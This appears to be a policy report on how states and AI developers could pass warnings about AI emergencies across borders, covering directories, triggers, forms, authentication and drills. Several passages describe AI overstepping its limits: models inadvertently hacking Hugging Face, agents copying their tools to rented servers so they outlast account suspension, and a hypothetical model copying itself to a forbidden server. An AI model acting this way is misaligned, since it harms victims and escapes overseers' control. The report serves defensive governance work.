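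It is unclear which UN body would run a directory for AI emergencies. UNIDIR reports that the July 2026 plenary of the Global Mechanism on ICT security included a request not to duplicate discussions in other UN processes, such as those on AI governance. But the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for debate and has no officials on call. If each body leaves emergency contacts to the other, nobody will collect the names. UNODA could manage the list because it already runs a similar website and tests its contacts, but its present mandate covers ICT incidents. That would include AI agents breaking into a hospital's network, but not a model helping someone make a dangerous pathogen.

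### The cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing their companies' unreleased models, separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet relies on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they affect users of the same algorithms everywhere. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

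This is slower than the emergencies a directory is mainly for, but it is a good test of how warnings pass between countries, because almost every government has something to protect.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. The US government was coordinating with AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (YAC News, 2026). Matthew Prince,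 head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had received a briefing but could not yet share the details.

European officials apparently learned much less. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (Зеркало.az, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report, describes governments discussing the warning with one another, the European Commission consulting internally, and officials reassuring the public without reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected important details to reach Europe late. Politico compared this to the spring of 2026, when Europeans had to interpret partial news from the United States about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that by 7 December officials feared they would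 have to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own digital infrastructure. Washington may have briefed some allies in secret, but these accounts suggest that any such briefing did not reach many of the people who needed it.

The public messages were also hard to interpret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that people were confusing two sets of findings. On 30 November, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged it to be no threat to cryptography in use. The alarming findings were separate and unpublished. The US standards agency NIST named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December and did not seem to address the private findings, so outside experts tried to work them out from the NSA's advice. One inferred an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves,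 and another said a reliable source had told him that a common curve was broken. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

#### Which contact could have carried the warning

The OSCE list was probably the best available route to Europe, since nearly every participating state is on it and CBM 16 already covers vulnerabilities. The US contact could have called a counterpart in Brussels or Berlin an hour before the public statement, distinguished between the two sets of findings and named someone to answer questions. The UN directory reaches further but has no secure channel. National CERTs could have used their own network if the NSA had told the American team enough. In each case, the contact's usefulness would have depended on what the agencies holding the secret let them say.

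The developers could also have called foreign governments themselves. Both had signed the Paris Call, which lists sharing "between companies and government" as one of the routes for alerts. The declaration does not specify which government. The companies have not published when they discovered and reported the weaknesses, so they may have told the US government before they signed. A company that gave details to the French government against the US government's wishes would take a serious legal and political risk.

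Telling fewer governments how the attack works reduces the risk of a leak. If each government independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, telling ten would carry a risk of about 10%, and telling all 125 in the UN directory a risk of about 72%. Some recipients would also have their own codebreakers, who might use the attack. Most governments only needed to know which algorithms to replace first, how urgent the work was and whom to ask. The NSA's public guidance already gave part of this advice by telling administrators to flag elliptic curves other than two specific ones. A warning system could send the protective advice to everyone and reserve details of the attack for the few people who have to check it.

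Secrecy also protects for only a limited time. The companies themselves wrote that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a rival finds the same weakness next month, countries that heard late will have lost a month of preparation. Less dangerous findings don't need to be secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. The company published them because neither affected systems in use.

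### An attack on hospitals in three countries

In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). An AI system may also attack even when no customer intends harm. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

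Suppose a criminal uses a stolen account at a developer in state D. He sets AI agents to break into hospitals in states E, F and G, copy patient records and lock the computers until someone pays. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, the developer's monitoring system raises an alarm. The agents will need another four hours to lock the first hospital's computers. Suspending the account slows the attack but does not stop it, because the agents have already copied their tools to rented servers, where an openly available model can run them.

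Unlike the victims, the developer has logs that contain the agents' instructions, the addresses they have already entered and perhaps the hospitals they plan to attack next. In the power-company case, state A discovered the attack when the lights went out, but here the developer may know about it before any hospital does. The table uses assumed times to show how quickly a well-drilled chain might pass the warning on.

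| Step | Time it takes | Time since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff confirm the attack and suspend the account | 30 minutes | 0:30 |
| Developer reaches D's national authority | 15 minutes | 0:45 |
| The authority reads the logs and decides which states to warn | 45 minutes | 1:30 |
| Contacts in E, F and G answer | 1 hour | 2:30 |
| The contacts reach the hospitals | 1 hour | 3:30 |

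The hospitals have half an hour left to disconnect the machines the agents would use. If the foreign contacts took as long to answer as the median state in the OSCE's 2016 check, the warning would reach the hospitals more than 16 hours after the alarm. If the developer took the full 72 hours that New York allows, the warning would take more than three days.

Three countries also have to answer, and if one contact is slow, that country's hospitals stay unprotected. In the Budapest network's test of February 2024, 56% of the parties answered within an hour. If E, F and G each had that chance, independently, all three would answer in time in only about 17% of cases. Even with a full day, all three would answer in 76% of cases. In the UN's test of December 2024, which allowed two days, 82% of listed states answered. At that rate, the chance that three listed states would all answer is 55%.

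D's authority could save time by sending a short first notice before it has finished going through the logs. The authority would tell E, F and G that their hospitals may be under attack and that details will follow, so each contact could start waking people up. Some of these notices would be false alarms. A contact who receives too many false alarms will stop hurrying, so the authority would have to record how often it was wrong.

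The developer could also call the hospitals directly, which would remove two steps. This may be the best thing to try first if a hospital has a security team. But a night receptionist would be right to hang up on an unfamiliar foreign company that told her to disconnect the computers. The developer also may not know which company runs a hospital's network, or whether disconnecting a particular system would endanger patients. E's health and cyber authorities are more likely to know.

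Warnings will often have to travel in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital in E notices strange activity and E's CERT suspects an AI agent. The CERT wants D's authority to find out which developer's service the agent is using and have the agent stopped. Under the Paris Call, developers commit to having fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. These mechanisms help only if E can reach someone able to use them, and they can't shut down copies of open models on other people's machines.

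### Who has to answer

Each state would have to name one authority with a duty to receive AI warnings from abroad and pass them on. In December 2026, a European official looking for an answer about cryptography could have tried the NSA, CISA, the White House or NIST, each of which had part of the information. A single authority would have to find out whatever it didn't already know. An intelligence agency is a poor choice for the role, even if it has the best mathematicians, because foreign governments know that it also breaks codes. A civilian cyber agency with a fast internal line to the intelligence service would gain their trust more easily.

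The authority needs a tested link to every major developer in its country. Some such link exists in the United States. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that NSA oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime". According to a Reuters report that Soghoian summarises, the NSA has proposed security clearances for people who work on new findings in cryptography, and a "first look" at those findings. These arrangements would bring information into the US government quickly, but they include no known step for passing it to other countries. The link also has to work in both directions, so that a hospital abroad can get an account suspended.

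A state with no large AI developer still needs a contact. In the invented case, states E, F and G may have no such developer, and their contacts' main job is to reach hospitals. In Nauru or Kiribati, the contact would almost certainly be someone who already handles cyber incidents. For such states, adding a second role to an existing directory entry is more realistic than creating a second directory.

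At least some authorities will need people who can judge a model's behaviour. The technical contact in a cyber directory can read a server log, but an agent's log may be thousands of pages of plans, commands and failed attempts. Someone has to decide whether the agents followed a criminal's instructions or went beyond them, and whether the model is likely to behave the same way for other customers. If the agents were following a criminal's instructions, suspending one account is enough, but a fault in the model could require restrictions on every account. The AI institutes have staff with these skills. States without them could arrange in advance to borrow an expert from a neighbour, as countries do with radiation specialists.

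A state could provide round-the-clock cover without keeping a model expert awake every night. As in the nuclear network, a police or civil protection control room could take the call and wake the specialists, if its staff had a current telephone list and permission to use it. Developers need similar cover, because a company that sells its service worldwide has customers at work during its own night. Its duty engineer should be able to suspend an account without waiting for a lawyer.

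### When to call and what to write

Without agreed triggers, some authorities will report every misbehaving chatbot and others nothing. The health regulations show how a short list of questions can help. A version for AI might ask:

- Could the event harm people or essential services in another state?
- Is it beyond the developer's power to stop?
- Has the model done something dangerous that its developer did not expect?
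- Could other states reduce the harm if they heard now?

A notification would be required if the answer to at least two questions is yes. For the hospital attack, at least three answers are yes. The cryptographic weaknesses also qualify, because the answers to the first and last questions are yes. The second is arguably yes too, since nobody can withdraw a mathematical fact. The Hugging Face incident is borderline because the third answer is yes, but the others depend on how far the models got and what else they could reach. A rule that leaves such cases to judgement is tolerable if officials may report them anyway without admitting fault.

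Deadlines should run from when the developer's staff confirm the event, whereas those in the health regulations run only from a government's own assessment. Good initial targets would be one hour for the first notice and 24 hours for a fuller account. Most developers would sometimes miss the one-hour target, but even a late notice would arrive well before the 72-hour or 15-day deadlines in American state laws.

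A standard form would keep tired people from forgetting important facts. As far as is known, the UN's example template for cyber messages has no fields for AI models. The next table shows a possible form, filled in for both cases, using only public information for the cryptographic case.

| Field | Hospital attack | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| System involved | Model and version; an open model is also running | Unreleased models from two companies |
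| Can the developer stop it? | In part; the account is closed, the rented servers are not | No |
| Who is at risk | Hospital addresses found in the logs | Users of the affected algorithms |
| What to do now | Disconnect remote access; search for the listed files | Move to post-quantum standards, critical systems first |
| What the sender does not know | Whether other accounts are involved | Whether anyone else has found the weaknesses |
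| Who may see the message | Hospitals and their suppliers | Protective advice for all; methods for a named few |
| Next update | In one hour | On a fixed date |

The field for what the sender does not know would have been especially useful in December, when people filled gaps in the official statements with guesses, some of which moved markets. Recipients who are told that the sender does not know the answer can at least stop looking for a hidden one.

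### Proving who is calling

A false warning could cause much of the harm of an attack without any break-in. If a convincing voice tells E's contact that agents are inside the hospitals, and the contact orders the hospitals offline, patients suffer. AI makes this kind of deception easier. UNIDIR reports that states at the July 2026 plenary described AI as a means of producing convincing phishing messages and deepfakes on a large scale. A familiar voice on the telephone or face on a screen is therefore weak evidence that the caller is genuine.

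The simplest defence against an impersonator is to hang up and call back on the number in the directory, which takes a few minutes. This fails if the number is out of date, or if an attacker has already persuaded the directory's manager to change it. Requests to change an entry should therefore go through the state's mission or another separate route, as Dominioni recommended for cyber directories.

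Digital signatures are stronger, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. But common signature systems use elliptic curves or RSA, and Prince advised people to assume that the December findings affect these older methods. A directory that relied on them could lose its means of authentication in the kind of emergency it was meant to handle. The directory should use post-quantum signatures from the start and keep a backup that involves no mathematics, such as sealed lists of single-use code words that officials hand over at their annual meeting.

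Contacts can also match their response to how sure they are that a message is genuine. E's contact could immediately ask hospitals to look for the listed files, since this does little harm if the message is fake. She could order a disconnection only after confirming the sender by a second route. Authentication proves only who sent a message, so D's authority may still be wrong about what the agents are doing.

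### Drills of increasing difficulty

The UN's ping test allows up to 48 hours for a reply, which would be far too slow for the hospital case. A directory for AI emergencies could borrow the nuclear network's three levels of testing. At the lowest level, a secretariat would telephone contacts and developers at random hours, several times a year, and record how long each took to answer with the right code word. Publishing the distribution of times, as the Council of Europe does, would show whether the median was improving and how long the slowest responses took.

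At the second level, contacts would receive a few pages of invented AI agent logs and have two hours to decide whether the event met the triggers, which states to warn and what to tell them. Comparing their answers would show whether officials in different countries interpret the triggers the same way. If only half of them would report the event, the problem is with the triggers, and adding staff will not fix it.

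The full rehearsal would run from a developer to real hospitals in several countries and last longer than one shift. It would be expensive, so holding it once every year or two is probably enough. According to NAMIB, Russia announced an initiative in July 2026 to hold cyber exercises under UN auspices, mainly to build capacity in developing countries. These exercises could include an AI scenario, but governments that distrust Russia might not want to reveal how slowly their hospitals respond. Regional groups could hold the detailed part among themselves and share only the times.

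### Whether anyone would report an embarrassing incident

A contact directory only helps if developers and governments are willing to report incidents. A company may fear lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. A government may not want to admit that a national champion has lost control of a model. If the incident involves a cryptographic weakness, a government may also keep quiet so that its own spies can use the flaw. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

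The events of 2026 offer some evidence against the most pessimistic view. Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings to the government, and OpenAI admitted in a report that it had reacted too slowly to the Hugging Face hack. But finding a flaw in someone else's mathematics makes a developer look good, and the hack had an outside victim who might have spoken up anyway. Because the two companies are withholding when they made their discoveries, outsiders can't check how promptly they reported to Washington.

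A government's incentive to hide an AI emergency depends largely on whether others will find out. An attack leaves traces in its victims' networks, security companies share findings, and researchers inside a developer may disclose what they know, although AI has no single equivalent of the radiation meters that exposed Chernobyl. The Paris Call's governments committed to offering whistleblowers secure channels. A directory should let any member ask another about a credible report from such sources and require an acknowledgement within 24 hours, as WHO can with rumours of an outbreak. Having to answer such questions would give a government less to gain from hiding an event that others will discover anyway.

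Companies should also be better off reporting an incident than staying silent. A company's lawyers will find it easier to approve a first notice if it admits no fault and regulators agree not to use it alone as grounds for a fine. Regulators could still punish the conduct that led to the incident. They could also penalize late reporting, so that a company that fears punishment would be safer reporting early.

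None of this would reveal an incident that stayed inside a developer's company. If an unreleased model copied itself to a forbidden server and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, no foreign CERT would detect it. Other governments would depend on the developer's country to have a reporting law and choose to share what it learned. The objection is therefore strong for near misses inside companies and for weaknesses that spies want to keep, but much weaker for an attack on hospitals, where the victims will notice eventually and an early warning mainly limits the damage.

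### Four ways to build it

Extending the UN cyber directory would require the least setup. The directory already has 125 states, a manager and a regular test, and every field is optional, so governments could add an AI contact without affecting those that don't want one. The thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, co-facilitated by Australia and Egypt, could propose the change. UNODA lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. But a new field needs consensus, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the permanent body has inherited the old divisions between states along with the directory. The extended directory would also still have slow replies, no secure channel and no duty to answer. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*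 reports that the EU wants the directory to complement existing channels, which would leave room for faster arrangements beside it.

A separate AI directory could have the right rules from the start, including links to developers, time limits in hours and coverage of events that are not ICT incidents. It would also take years to negotiate among all UN members, given that the cyber directory took ten. A smaller group, such as the governments that signed the Paris Call, could name contacts within weeks and invite others to join. Small states would then have one more list to maintain, unless the two directories shared their entries.

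The AI institutes have the expertise that cyber contacts lack, and some of their staff already know each other from joint tests. They could judge the logs in the hospital case better than most CERTs. However, their job is to evaluate models, so they usually have no power to order a hospital to go offline and no reason to keep staff on call overnight. The network also started with only ten members. It makes more sense as a pool of specialists for other countries' contacts to consult than as the first point of contact.

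Bilateral hotlines are best for the most dangerous conversations. If an American model appears to be attacking Chinese power stations, Beijing will want an answer from Washington within minutes, and neither government will discuss its evidence in front of 120 others. The planned channel between them is therefore worth finishing, starting with named staff and a shared definition of an incident. But connecting every pair of UN members would take 18,528 hotlines, and a line between Washington and Beijing helps a hospital in E only if someone in one of those capitals also calls E.

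The best plan is probably to divide the work. The UN directory could give every state an AI contact, even if that person is the existing technical contact. A smaller group that includes the developers' home countries could agree to night cover, code words and drills. The institutes would supply experts, and the line between Washington and Beijing would handle suspicions that neither government wants to share. The plan is weakest if a developer's home country doesn't join the smaller group. In the hospital case, every warning starts in D, so if D stayed outside, even well-prepared members would hear nothing in time. The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based, has not signed even the Paris Call.
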